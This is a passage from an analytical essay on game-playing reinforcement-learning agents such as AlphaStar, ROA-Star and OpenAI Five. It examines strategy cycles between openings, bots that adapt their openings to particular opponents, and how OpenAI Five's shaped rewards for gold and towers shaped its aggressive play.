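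Perfect play can therefore include regular rushes. The rush does no better on average than the other two openings, but a player who never rushed would let the opponent play greedily in every game.

A perfect player uses each opening in proportion to the edge between the other two. If the rush's edge over greedy play rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the perfect player rushes less often, in 19% of games, because safe play becomes more valuable. If greedy play's edge over safe play rises from 0.15 to 0.30, the perfect player rushes more often, in 38% of games. Stronger rewards for investment can therefore lead to more rushing.

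An agent can also rush regularly and still fit the strong prediction that an agent trained to win will put growth before attack in most games. Greedy and safe players both build an extra base first, so the perfect player in the example puts growth first in 77% of games. With the other two matchups unchanged, rushes would make up most of its games only if greedy play beat safe play more than 75% of the time.

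The equilibrium mix is cautious, and other choices win more against an opponent with known habits. Always playing greedily scores 0.06 against an opponent who plays safely in 60% of games, greedily in 30% and rushes in 10%, while the equilibrium mix scores 0. Scouting can reveal the opponent's choice. Inven Global's *Park Sang-hyun Defeats 'Ultimate Weapon' Lee Young-ho to Secure Back-to-Back Titles* (2026) describes the deciding game of a South Korean final in Brood War, the 1998 expansion of the first StarCraft. Park's scouting Drone found that Lee was taking a very early second base. Park called back the Drone that was about to start his own second base, built an early Spawning Pool instead, and won.

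### Do cycles survive strong play?

Strategies that beat one another in a circle, as these three openings do, are called non-transitive. Vinyals and colleagues counted such cycles of three among the players in AlphaStar's league, including a trio only if each player beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and about 200 that involved only main agents.

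The gap is too large to be explained by the exploiters outnumbering the main agents. Almost 900 players can form about 120 million trios, and roughly 2.5% of those were cycles. Even if only one player in five was a main agent, the main agents could form almost a million trios, and their 200 cycles would be about 0.02% of those.

The main agents may still have had rock-paper-scissors matchups. The openings in the three-way example win 57.5% to 65% of games in their good matchups, so a count with a 70% threshold would miss that cycle. The main agents in the table were also successive copies of three learners. Newer copies consistently beat older ones, so there were few rival styles at the same skill level.

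Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at DeepMind argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that the pattern is general. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, where height represents strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything, widest at intermediate skill, and narrow again near perfect play.

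To test this on small games such as Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four, they sampled about 1,000 programs per game, including some that tried to lose. They computed the equilibrium mix of all the programs, set aside the programs in it as the first layer, and repeated the process with the rest. The layers of middling strength contained the most programs. Their StarCraft II data came from AlphaStar's league, so the StarCraft result isn't independent of the counts above. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in games people played online.

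Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that ten-minute games of StarCraft or Dota contain cycles at least 2^36,000 strategies long. The proof uses contrived players who signal their identity through their early moves and then win or lose according to a prearranged table. Nobody plays this way, so the proof shows that there are many cycles among weak strategies, but not how many there are among strong ones.

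StarCraft may have more viable strategies than chess at the highest level of play. Chess players can see the whole board, so a perfect player never needs to randomize between strategies. StarCraft players commit resources in secret, as in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing soldiers among several battlefields. Czarnecki and colleagues found that in Blotto, the number of strategies at each skill level kept growing as play got stronger. StarCraft is less extreme because players can scout, but even perfect play probably still involves some randomizing between rushes and expansions.

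### Programs that adjust to the opponent

The clearest case of an agent learning to build different economies against different opponents is LastOrder, a Brood War program that plays Zerg. *Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft* (Xu, Kuang and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works. LastOrder chose among 54 high-level actions, including opening a new base, and hand-written rules carried them out. It did not learn from human games.

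LastOrder received a single reward at the end of each game, equal to the difference between the two sides' in-game scores, divided by the higher score and reduced for longer games. The score counts resources as well as units and buildings, so the reward depended on more than whether LastOrder won.

Xu and colleagues trained LastOrder against six bots. After 24 hours on 1,000 machines, it won nearly all its games against almost all of them. One bot, Ximp, waits behind defensive buildings until it can attack with Carriers, which are powerful flying units. Against Ximp, LastOrder learned to open several bases quickly and make workers. Against Skynet, which attacks early, it learned to build defences and soldiers first.

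LastOrder played Ximp and Skynet, both Protoss bots, with the same network and the same reward, so the difference in its openings must come from the opponents. This comparison is cleaner than any in AlphaStar's record. However, Xu and colleagues describe the two openings only in words and do not give worker or base counts.

The reward still affected how much LastOrder learned. When Xu and colleagues replaced it with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, LastOrder won almost none of its games against Ximp, so we can't tell which economy that reward would have favoured. Removing the network's memory of earlier observations slightly hurt its results against both Protoss bots. Xu and colleagues suggest that without it, LastOrder had more trouble telling opponents of the same race apart.

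AIUR, a Protoss bot by Florian Richoux, adjusts in a simpler way. It learns only which of its hand-written openings to use, based on its past results against each opponent. It saved the results of 2,932 games from the 2018 contest at CIG, a conference on computational intelligence and games. The table gives its win rates overall and against three opponents. ZZZKBot rushes with Zerglings, LetaBot saves up for one large attack, and Locutus was among the strongest bots of the time.

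| AIUR's opening | All opponents | ZZZKBot | LetaBot | Locutus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese (cannon rush) | 49% of 331 | 0% of 8 | 0% of 3 | 9% of 34 |
| Rush (Dark Templar) | 44% of 559 | 0% of 9 | 20% of 5 | 0% of 17 |
| Aggressive (four Zealots, dropped by air) | 71% of 422 | 0% of 6 | 25% of 4 | 0% of 10 |
| Fast expansion (Nexus first) | 46% of 425 | 0% of 7 | 48% of 85 | 0% of 20 |
| Macro (strong mid-game army) | 53% of 361 | 0% of 16 | 40% of 5 | 0% of 12 |
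| Defensive | 65% of 834 | 19% of 79 | 0% of 3 | 8% of 13 |

AIUR settled on defence against ZZZKBot and on a fast expansion against LetaBot, as the three-way example would suggest. The overall column is a poor guide to which opening is best, because AIUR used each opening mostly against the opponents it worked on. For example, AIUR played 84 of its 422 aggressive games against one bot, TitanIron, and won 83% of those 84. Many cells cover only a few games, so AIUR may have dropped some good openings after bad luck.

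The cannon rush's success also depended on the map. Against Locutus and PurpleWave, the two strongest opponents, it won 10 of 64 games on maps with four starting positions and none of 18 on smaller maps. A likely reason is that the defender has more places to search on a larger map and finds the cannons later.

The same rush can be a bot's best opening against one opponent and its worst against another. InfestedArtosis, a Zerg bot, came last in the 2023 StarCraft: Brood War contest at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games. With its earliest Zergling rush, it won 35 of 78 games against PurpleWave, which came third, and none of 30 against Dragon, which came seventh. With an early second Hatchery, it won about 30% of its games against each.

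A bot that finds the right opening by trial and error also loses games while it learns. *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)*, by David Churchill, who organises the AIIDE contest, describes how UAlbertaBot, a bot from the University of Alberta, learned to choose among three openings in 2012. It settled on its Zealot rush because the other two worked badly, and it came third. Churchill calculates that it would have come second if it had rushed in every game.

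### How bots that always rush have fared

UAlbertaBot came second of 13 at AIIDE in 2011 by sending Zealots at the enemy continuously and never retreating. The top three finishers that year formed a cycle. Skynet beat UAlbertaBot in 26 of 30 games, UAlbertaBot beat AIUR in 29 of 30, and AIUR beat Skynet in 19 of 30. Someone who had to enter one of these three bots against an opponent with the same choice should pick Skynet 48% of the time, AIUR 38% and UAlbertaBot 14%, by the arithmetic of the three-way example.

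Rushes also beat stronger economic bots. Overmind won the 2010 contest by defending an early expansion and then attacking with Mutalisks, a Zerg flying unit. Its team did not enter in 2011 because, according to Churchill's account of their explanation, rushes from all three races beat it easily.

ZZZKBot did better than any other pure rusher. It came second of 22 at AIIDE in 2015, winning 87.83% of its games and finishing less than a percentage point behind the winner, and it won in 2017. In their slides for the *2019 AIIDE Starcraft AI Competition*, Churchill and Kelly (2019) summarise the relations between strategies as rush beats expand, expand beats defend, and defend beats rush. They also trace a cycle of wins through the whole 2017 top ten, in which the seventh-placed bot beat ZZZKBot.

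A cycle this long needs only a few upsets, four in this case, so it is weaker evidence of rock-paper-scissors than its length suggests. Churchill and Kelly found no real cycle in 2019, when ZZZKBot entered again and finished outside the top five.

Rushers did worse in 2023. UAlbertaBot came eighth of nine, and the results analysis *AIIDE 2023* (2023) notes that it rushes with every race and won 30% of its games. That figure includes other openings it tried when it was losing. Its three main rushes won 47% of 1,321 games, while everything else won 9% of 963. The organisers have since run a 2024 contest, in which a newer rusher may have done better, and AIIDE's *Call for StarCraft AI Competition* announces another for 2026.

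UAlbertaBot came third in the student division of the 2012 Student StarCraft AI Tournament (SSCAIT) using only the Zealot rush. *AI showmatch Monster vs Stardust* records that Monster and Stardust met in the final of the 2020–21 tournament. Stardust tends to win with one big attack, and its wins are often quicker than its losses. It also came second at AIIDE in 2023 with an 83% win rate. Aggression can therefore still succeed, at least for a bot that also fights well.

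The decline of the pure rushers fits the spinning-top picture, in which simple counters matter less as the field improves. But in 2019 the organisers entered versions of ZZZKBot and UAlbertaBot from earlier years, while rivals had kept improving, so an old economic bot might have fallen just as far in the rankings.

### How people beat AlphaStar

DeepMind tested AlphaStar anonymously on Blizzard's online service, so people had little chance to learn its habits. DeepMind stopped testing a half-trained version after players recognized it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how well people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

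MaNa had that chance to some extent in January 2019, having already lost five games to earlier agents. In the live exhibition, he flew Immortals to the edge of AlphaStar's base in a Warp Prism transport and pulled them out whenever its army came back to defend. AlphaStar kept turning its whole army around and never built a suitable flying unit to chase the transport, which gave MaNa time to build an army that could win. His opponent was an early prototype, so the game is weak evidence about the stronger October version.

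In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent (2023) report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush in the replays DeepMind released. They attribute these losses to poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely looked for signs of what its opponent was doing. In a game described in *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II* (2023), AlphaStar built no anti-air defences before a strong player's Oracles arrived and killed its workers. That paper uses the game to contrast AlphaStar with its own agent, so the game may not be typical.

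The cannon rushes are surprising because AlphaStar's later league agents had learned to beat that attack. Learning to stop a cannon rush by another league agent was evidently not enough to stop one by a human player.

### What ROA-Star changed

Huang, Wu and colleagues built ROA-Star, which plays only Protoss against Protoss on one map, to fix these weaknesses. They first rebuilt AlphaStar's league with less computing power and found that its exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. They attributed this to the exploiters' growing difficulty in discovering a winning strategy by free exploration, whereas DeepMind had taken the same trend in its own league as a sign of robust main agents. The human cannon rushes support Huang and colleagues' interpretation, because they showed that weaknesses remained.

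Their remedy was to give most exploiters a particular strategy to practise. They grouped the strategies in about 121,000 human games and kept 193 of them, each summarised by the statistic z that AlphaStar also used. When an exploiter starts afresh, it gets one of three roles:

- In 30% of cases, it copies the current main agent and refines one of the strategies that agent wins with most often.
- In 50%, it starts from human imitation and learns a strategy that the main agent carries out badly.
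- In 20%, it explores freely, as in AlphaStar.

The exploiters that learn neglected strategies needed a new reward. With AlphaStar's reward for resembling a human build order, agents collected most of the points by making the common units and skipped the crucial ones. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only until the first mistake. In tests on six unusual build orders, agents with the old reward never got the last item right, while agents with the new one got it right 50% to 80% of the time once they had completed the earlier steps.

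ROA-Star also trains a separate network on human games to predict what the opponent is hiding, including its units, its research and whether it has built anything outside its base. The agent sees this network's internal summary. Every 30 seconds it earns a reward if its scouting has made the predictions more accurate:

reward = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0)

H is the prediction error, and t_min is the moment in the next 30 seconds when that error is lowest. A rising error is not penalized, since the opponent's position naturally becomes harder to predict as the game goes on. ROA-Star therefore learned from winning, matching human strategies and scouting.

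Adding the prediction network and scouting reward to AlphaStar's method led agents to find enemy buildings sooner and change their own first advanced building to suit the opponent. They built more Photon Cannons against Dark Templar, for example. Their win rate against one Stalker attack rose from 22% to 52%, and against three other strategies by 6 to 10 percentage points. Huang and colleagues don't report whether the agents also made more or fewer workers, so the tests show that the agents adapted their defence to the opponent but not whether they adapted their economy.

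After ten days of training, the complete ROA-Star agent won at least 44% of its games against every agent in either league. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 1% of its games against its toughest opponent. The rebuilt version had much less training than the original, so the original would probably have done better.

Huang and colleagues then paid three professionals to play 20 games each, in two sessions a week apart, and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12–8 against Cyan and drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as the players studied its replays and tried new strategies. Huang and colleagues conclude that none of the players found a strategy that could beat it continually.

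An agent that played the equilibrium mix would produce this kind of record against equally skilled opponents, because nothing they learned about its openings could push its win rate below 50%. If people were slowly finding an agent's weaknesses, its win rate would also start above 50% and fall towards it, but would then keep falling. Twenty games per player is too few to distinguish the two cases.

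## Why did OpenAI Five fight first and gather later?

OpenAI Five started from random play and never imitated human games, so it couldn't copy how people manage an economy, as AlphaStar did. OpenAI instead rewarded it for the gold its heroes collected, but early in training it still tended to fight rather than gather.

### How its play changed

Berner and colleagues write that the early agent prioritized large group fights over gathering resources for later. It could win in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but when the other team avoided fights, the agent fell far behind, couldn't recover, and often lost after more than 45 minutes.

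As training continued, the agent began to concentrate gold and experience in its strongest heroes, as human teams do. It still relied on group battles and pressed hard when it was well ahead, but when it was behind it avoided fights and gathered resources. The final agent moved heroes between areas of the map much more often than people do. It also used consumable items and abilities with long recharge times more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better moment.

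This account summarises comments by human players. Berner and colleagues say that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the reward probably influenced it. They don't say when the changes happened or publish figures for gold over time.

Fighting also came first only among agents that could already play a little. In its June post introducing the program, OpenAI (2018) describes heroes wandering aimlessly in the first games. After several hours of training they farmed and fought over the middle lane, and after several days they walked to their outer towers to farm. They became good at the five-hero push, in which the whole team groups up to destroy towers, only with further training. The post covers an earlier agent than the one that played in 2019, but the order makes sense because hitting a nearby creep requires a much shorter plan than coordinating five heroes.

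The June agent wasn't good at farming, however. The professional commentator Blitz estimated that its last-hitting, the skill of landing the final blow on a creep, was about as good as a median player's. It still beat amateur teams by taking towers before they could organise a defence.

### Short wins and long defeats

Berner and colleagues list 24 games against strong human teams, with the length of each.

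| Period | Wins | Median length of a win | Losses | Length of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June to August 2018 | 7 | 21:38 | 5 | 35:47 to 52:29 |
| October 2018 to April 2019 | 12 | about 28 minutes | 0 | none |

Eight of the 24 games lasted more than 35 minutes. OpenAI Five lost the five it played by August 2018 and won the three it played afterwards. Two of the later wins, against Team Lithium, took more than 48 minutes. These results are better evidence that the agent had learned to win long games than the players' comments are. To win them, it needed some way of keeping up economically.

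Five of the seven early wins ended when the humans surrendered, so those games might otherwise have gone on for some time. The list of games gives 31:33 as the length of three games and 20:51 as the length of two, which suggests copying errors. If the June win listed at 31:33 actually lasted longer, the early agent may have won one long game after all.

The final agent remained aggressive. In the first game against the world champions OG in April 2019, it killed three heroes in a row at about 18 minutes, regrouped in the middle lane and estimated a 95% chance of winning. It took another 20 minutes to win. In the second game it was destroying barracks, the buildings that guard the entrance to a base, at 17 minutes, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. That game ended at 20:51. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team*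 says the agent still leaned towards short-term strategies and won mainly because its early gambles worked. That may be true of the OG games, but it doesn't explain the wins over Team Lithium.

### What the reward paid for

The result of a game gives an agent little guidance about its early moves, so Berner and colleagues also rewarded events that Dota 2 players generally consider good. They used their own knowledge of the game to set the weights of these rewards at the start of the project, and later made only minor changes. OpenAI Five therefore got some of its economic values from people, though it didn't learn its moves from them.

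A hero earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold it gained and 0.002 for each unit of experience. Every hero on the team earned 5 points for winning and another 5 for wearing down the enemy Ancient from full health to zero. Every hero also earned points for towers and barracks, two-thirds of them gradually as the building lost health and the rest when it fell.

How a hero weighed gold against victory depended on a setting called team spirit, written τ. If a hero's own reward is ρᵢ and the team's average reward is ρ̄, the hero received

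rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

At τ = 0, each hero received only its own reward, so a win was worth 5 / 0.006, or about 833 gold. At τ = 1, the five heroes shared all rewards equally, so one unit of gold earned by any of them gave each hero a reward of 0.0012. A win still gave each hero 5, making it worth about 4,170 gold.

| Event | Points for each hero | Equivalent gold at τ = 0 | Equivalent gold at τ = 1 |
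|---|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | 833 | 4,167 |
| Destroying one enemy barracks | 6 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Destroying a tower next to the barracks | 4.5 | 750 | 3,750 |
| Destroying an outermost tower | 2.25 | 375 | 1,875 |

These figures leave out two further adjustments, described below, but they still show how far the agent's goal was from simply winning. Destroying one barracks earned more reward than winning the game. Killing a creep earned a hero about 0.4 points, after a small correction that reduced the reward for the creep's gold and experience, so a dozen creeps were worth about as much to a selfish hero as a win.

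Gathering was therefore partly a goal in itself for OpenAI Five, as mining is for an agent trained on Blizzard's StarCraft II score. So its farming alone is not evidence that it had discovered that gold helps it win.

### Out-earning the other team

Berner and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, because one team's gain in Dota 2 is the other's loss.

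After the subtraction, a team gained net reward from farming only if it collected more gold than its opponent. Stopping an enemy hero from collecting 100 gold was worth 0.6 points to the team as a whole, as much as collecting another 100 gold. In StarCraft II, a raid that kills workers helps the raider only through its effect on later fights, but OpenAI Five was rewarded immediately for suppressing the enemy's income. Under this reward, an aggressive move could therefore also be an economic one.

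Because of the subtraction, losing also carried a 5-point penalty. The difference between winning and losing was therefore 10 points, which doubled the value of a win to about 1,670 gold at τ = 0 and 8,330 at τ = 1.

The other adjustment concerned time. Heroes become so much stronger during a game that a late-game hero can kill many creeps with one stroke. Without a correction, most of the reward would have come late and the agent would have neglected the opening. Berner and colleagues therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by

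0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. The factor is 0.36 at 20 minutes and about 0.10 at 45 minutes. By then, with the subtraction left aside, a win was worth about 8,300 gold to a selfish hero and 41,500 to one with full team spirit. Winning thus became steadily more important compared with gathering as a game went on.

The factor that shrank rewards as the game went on also favoured early attacks over later ones. Destroying a tower ten minutes sooner earned 67% more reward, whether or not it made the agent more likely to win. The factor raised the reward for early gold by the same proportion, so it didn't favour pushing over farming, but it did reward getting a lead quickly.

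### Where the reward and winning came apart

Potential-based shaping is a way to add rewards to a game without changing which strategy is best. Each position gets a score, and the agent receives the change in that score, so it loses the reward for reaching a good position when it leaves that position. Berner and colleagues modelled OpenAI Five's reward loosely on this method but note that its guarantees don't apply. One reason is that a hero kept its reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

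While debugging, a team member replaced 128 of the network's learned numbers with zeros, and the altered agent beat the original in about 55% of games. Berner and colleagues suspect that training had never found this improvement because it raised the win rate but left the shaped reward about the same.

An agent rewarded for gold might even delay a win to keep farming. Suppose a team with full team spirit could end the game at 20 minutes. With the 14-minute horizon that OpenAI used by the end, and leaving out experience and the smaller rewards, the team would get more reward from farming than from finishing only while each of its heroes earned about 270 more gold a minute than the average opponent. At 40 minutes the required difference is about 560, because the time factor has reduced the reward for gold. The incentive to stall was fairly weak, and any risk of losing the lead would weaken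 it further.

OpenAI Five showed little sign of stalling in its published games. In its second game against OG, it won within about four minutes of attacking the barracks. This is modest evidence against the surplus prediction, because the agent had an explicit reason to gather more than it needed and still finished games. But nobody has run the cleaner test of restarting won positions and comparing an immediate attack with further farming.

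### Why paying for gold did not produce a farmer

A group could also earn reward quickly by destroying towers. Five heroes who destroyed an outermost tower together earned 2.25 points each before the adjustments, plus whatever the tower's gold was worth. To match the 2.25 points by killing creeps, a selfish hero needed five or six, and a team with full team spirit needed about 28 between them. If five heroes can take a tower in the time they would need to kill 28 creeps, grouping up earns more reward, even if the game never reaches a result.

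OpenAI interpreted the heroes' grouping in two different ways. In June 2018 it said that the agent gave up gold from farming to control the map, and took this as evidence that the agent was sacrificing short-term rewards for long-term ones. Berner and colleagues later described a stage when all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought anyone who came. They called this a local minimum, meaning a habit that is better than any small change to it but worse than some quite different way of playing. Staying together brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources of the other lanes.

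Both readings can be right, because taking a tower gives a group a lasting advantage and wandering down a lane looking for fights may not. Killing creeps earns gold within seconds, while map control helps later, partly by making farming safer, and a team may have to stop farming to get it.

OpenAI added a penalty to discourage the single-lane habit. In each training game, it randomly assigned every hero to some of the lanes and, until a randomly chosen moment, took away 0.15 points for each second the hero spent elsewhere. At that rate, about 33 seconds in the wrong lane cancelled out the reward for a win. The penalty may therefore partly explain why the later agent spread its heroes more widely across the map. Berner and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty and found little difference in the agent's rating, but they didn't report whether the penalty changed how the heroes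 spread out.

The training opponents probably mattered as well. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. If both sides like to fight, neither learns much about an enemy who refuses, and the early agent lost to opponents who refused. A copy that avoided a bad fight and farmed instead would have started to win, and later versions would then have had to learn to counter it. The same process may have ended the cannon rushes in AlphaStar's league, but OpenAI hasn't published records that would confirm it for OpenAI Five.

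Gathering seems to have increased because the agent learned how gold helps it win later fights. The reward itself can't explain the increase. Over the run, OpenAI raised team spirit from 0.3 to 1, which cut a hero's reward for its own gold by almost three-quarters but left the reward for a win unchanged. Gold was therefore becoming less rewarding relative to winning during the same months in which the agent learned to gather when behind. OpenAI also raised the agent's horizon from one minute to 14, which may also have contributed.

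A long horizon in the reward doesn't guarantee plans of the same length. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), a companion study, looked for plans in the network's internal state and reports evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead, which is long enough to gather the team for an attack. The agent could still have farmed sensibly without a detailed plan for the gold, if it had learned in training that richer positions tend to end well.

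### Which heroes got the gold

Dota 2 teams usually give most of their gold to one or two heroes, called cores, who become very strong with enough of it. The other heroes, called supports, stay poor and help the cores. This is a kind of investment, since the team is weaker while its cores are collecting gold and stronger later.

Team spirit (τ) affects whether a learning agent can discover that it should leave gold for the heroes who will use it best. At τ = 0, a support that leaves a creep for a core gives up 0.4 points of reward and gets nothing back directly. At τ = 1, both heroes get the same reward whichever of them kills the creep, so the team can send the gold to whoever will use it best. Berner and colleagues found that low team spirit helped at the start of training because each hero got a clearer signal about its own actions. By late November 2018 they had raised it to 1. This increase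 may help explain why the agent came to concentrate gold in its strongest heroes.

Dotabuff, a Dota 2 statistics site, studied the replays of the two games against OG and found that gold and levels were spread much more evenly across OpenAI Five's heroes than is usual among professionals. The better farmers pulled ahead over time, but by less than in professional games. The June 2018 agent also gave its supports a lot of early gold and experience. OpenAI noted that this made the team's damage peak sooner, so it could push its advantage and win quickly.

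Under the payback model, spreading resources evenly suits an early decisive fight, while concentrating them suits a late one. OpenAI Five's shift towards concentration is consistent with preparing for longer games, and the evenness that remained is consistent with still preparing for early fights.

Dotabuff also explained how the agent could roam so much without falling behind economically. From about level three, its heroes kept leaving their lanes to attack enemies elsewhere. When one of two heroes leaves a lane, the other stays and collects the experience, so the team loses little. A successful ambush gains more than the team lost by making the trip. Dotabuff judged that OpenAI Five's heroes had more levels in total than OG's. The broadcast didn't show the early experience totals, so this judgement rests on watching the heroes' levels.

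If a team ambushes five times in ten minutes and its total experience is higher at the end, its aggression was part of its economy, like worker raids that cover an expansion in StarCraft II.

### Scripted purchases and early buybacks

Dota 2 players spend gold on items, some of which make a hero farm faster while others mainly help it fight. Choosing between them is the closest the game comes to choosing between a worker and a soldier. A script written by OpenAI made that choice for OpenAI Five. In training, OpenAI varied the script's buying order by deleting items and inserting others that people often buy for that hero. The system used no other human game data.

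A script also bought consumables such as healing items, and until a certain point in the game it replaced each one as the agent used it. On Reddit, OpenAI team member nadipity confirmed that the agent didn't really choose when to buy healing items or wards, which reveal part of the map. The script assigned the buying of shared items to the heroes that the network predicted would finish poorest, as human players customarily do.

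This may explain part of the final agent's readiness to use up its resources. When it drank a healing item, another would arrive, and the agent had already been rewarded for the gold that bought the replacement. Healing from half to full health also earned a hero about 0.56 points, the same as gaining 94 gold. OpenAI Five's reward mostly left out the drawbacks of using an item early, which a human player weighs when saving it for a better moment.

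The agent did control one important use of gold, the buyback, which lets a dead hero pay to return at once instead of waiting. Professionals usually save buybacks for a critical fight. According to Dotabuff, from about level nine OpenAI Five bought back most of its heroes instantly, sent them to heal and set them to farming again. Dotabuff thought this kept the team's lead in experience and let all five heroes fight at any time, though in a human player it would look like frustration.

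An early buyback is an investment because it spends gold now to gain more time to gather. It is hard to say whether OpenAI Five's early buybacks were good investments. The shaped reward did not fall when a hero spent gold, and buying back let the hero return to earn more points sooner. But the spending delayed items, which would lower the agent's reward only through weaker fights. Irpan thought early buybacks might have real value but was unsure whether they made sense or the bot was simply playing oddly.

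The agent also began making buyback decisions late, because a script controlled them until 14 December 2018. When OpenAI first tried handing over control all at once, the agent used buybacks worse than the script had, then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which every player misused them. OpenAI had to introduce the change gradually, in a growing share of training games.

### Rules that suited an attacking team

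Until August 2018, OpenAI Five played a version of Dota 2 that made constant attacking easier. In the ordinary game, each team had a single courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes and that enemies can kill. OpenAI's version gave every hero its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) reported that the extra couriers had led to the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle". The couriers kept bringing healing items, so injured heroes could keep attacking when they would normally have had to return to base.

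OpenAI Five played this way in its public match on 5 August 2018 against a team of former professionals and commentators. According to GosuGamers' *Bots decimate humans in the OpenAI exhibition match*, the agent turned an early advantage in the first game into a rapid push on the towers with all five heroes. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* noted its skill at starting fights quickly and precisely. It won the first two games in under 25 minutes each, then lost the third after the audience deliberately picked a bad line-up for it.

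On 18 August, OpenAI switched training to a single courier. Days later, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, Dota 2's world championship, to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and a group of Chinese stars. It had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. The Wire reported that its heroes seemed to avoid splitting up even when staying together served no purpose, and that they played as if items would still reach them anywhere.

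OpenAI didn't blame the couriers for the defeats, though that way of playing looks like a habit left over from the old rules. The match list supports this, because the agent had trouble with long games against strong opponents before the rules changed. On 9 August, with the extra couriers still in place, it lost two of three private games to the professional team Team Secret, after about 39 and 49 minutes.

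More training seems to have mattered most. OpenAI reported that by April 2019 it had used eight times as much computing power for training as before The International, and that the new version won 99.9% of its games against the old one. The new version also beat professionals in three games with the line-ups used at The International, so those heroes weren't the obstacle either.

The final agent's games were still limited to a pool of 17 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. The earlier rules OpenAI set out before the August match also banned the Quelling Blade, which makes killing creeps easier, and the Boots of Travel, which help a hero move between distant lanes. Each of these bans would tend to hurt a team that wanted to spread out and farm.

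The small pool of heroes may have mattered more. One reader of Dotabuff's article argued that grouping up worked because the heroes best at killing waves of creeps and holding towers weren't available. The reader thought one such hero could delay the game until a team with richer cores became too strong to fight. The argument is plausible but untested. OpenAI trained with up to 25 heroes for several weeks, but play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players before the OG match, and OpenAI went back to 17.

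Berner and colleagues could separate the effect of the extra couriers from other causes by studying Rerun, a second agent they trained from scratch in two months in 2019, entirely under the final rules. Rerun beat the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. It never had extra couriers, so if its early versions also preferred group fights to farming, the couriers can't have been the cause. The researchers replayed one of the OG games through successive versions of Rerun to see how the estimates of the winner improved, but they didn't describe how those versions played.

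## Does a longer horizon or a reward for winning alone change the balance?

OpenAI Five learned to gather resources when it was behind in the same months that OpenAI lengthened its horizon from 60 seconds to 840. The longer horizon could explain the change, because a hero who farms gives up a fight now to be stronger later. Berner and colleagues varied the horizon in one experiment and removed every reward except the one for winning in another. In both, they measured how strong the agents became but not how much gold the agents gathered.

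### How much a delayed payoff counts

With a horizon H = T / (1 − γ), a reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value. The table applies this to a team that gives up 100 gold now for a larger amount five minutes later.

| Horizon | Where OpenAI used it | Weight of a reward five minutes away | Gold needed then to justify giving up 100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | Shortest in the horizon experiment | 0.001 | about 79,000 |
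| 60 seconds | Start of the main run | 0.007 | about 15,000 |
| 180 seconds | Starting agent in the horizon experiment | 0.19 | 530 |
| 360 seconds | End of Rerun, the second agent | 0.43 | 230 |
| 720 seconds | Longest in the horizon experiment | 0.66 | 150 |
| 840 seconds | End of the main run | 0.70 | 140 |
| One hour | Run rewarded only for the result | 0.92 | 109 |

The table leaves out a factor that shrank all of OpenAI Five's rewards, except the one for winning, by 40% every ten minutes. Combined with the 14-minute horizon, this discounted future gold about as steeply as an eight-minute horizon would. It didn't necessarily discourage farming, because heroes collect gold faster as a game goes on.

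The horizon also affected how much weight OpenAI Five gave to winning. The difference between winning and losing was 10 points. With a 60-second horizon, a win ten minutes away was worth less to a hero than one unit of gold. With full team spirit and a 180-second horizon it was worth about 300 gold, and with an 840-second horizon about 4,100, again leaving out the time factor. So at the start of the main run, the agent was in effect pursuing gold, experience and towers until the last few minutes of a game, and the result hardly mattered before then. Lengthening the horizon made the agent more patient and also changed its main goal, so a change in its play could come from either.

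### The horizon experiment

Berner and colleagues took an agent they had trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training copies of it with horizons of 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds. They started from a skilled agent because they expected skilled agents, unlike beginners, to plan far ahead. They found that versions with longer horizons beat the original agent more often, though the gains shrank at the long end, and concluded that their training method could learn from rewards six to twelve minutes away.

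In its June 2018 post, OpenAI wrote that researchers, including its own, had generally believed that long horizons would need fundamentally new methods. Other projects used much shorter horizons. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent for one-on-one matches in Honor of Kings, a Chinese game similar to Dota 2. Its discount halved the value of a reward every 46 seconds, which corresponds to a horizon of just over a minute.

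The experiment covered only around 2,000 versions of the network, while Rerun went through about 56,000. Rerun also suggests that the longest horizons weren't essential. OpenAI raised Rerun's horizon from three minutes to six after about 20 days, when its TrueSkill rating was already 232. The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG was rated 254. OpenAI had planned to raise the horizon to 14 minutes, but Rerun caught up with OpenAI Five before that. Berner and colleagues therefore list the increase from six minutes to 14 among the changes that didn't matter.

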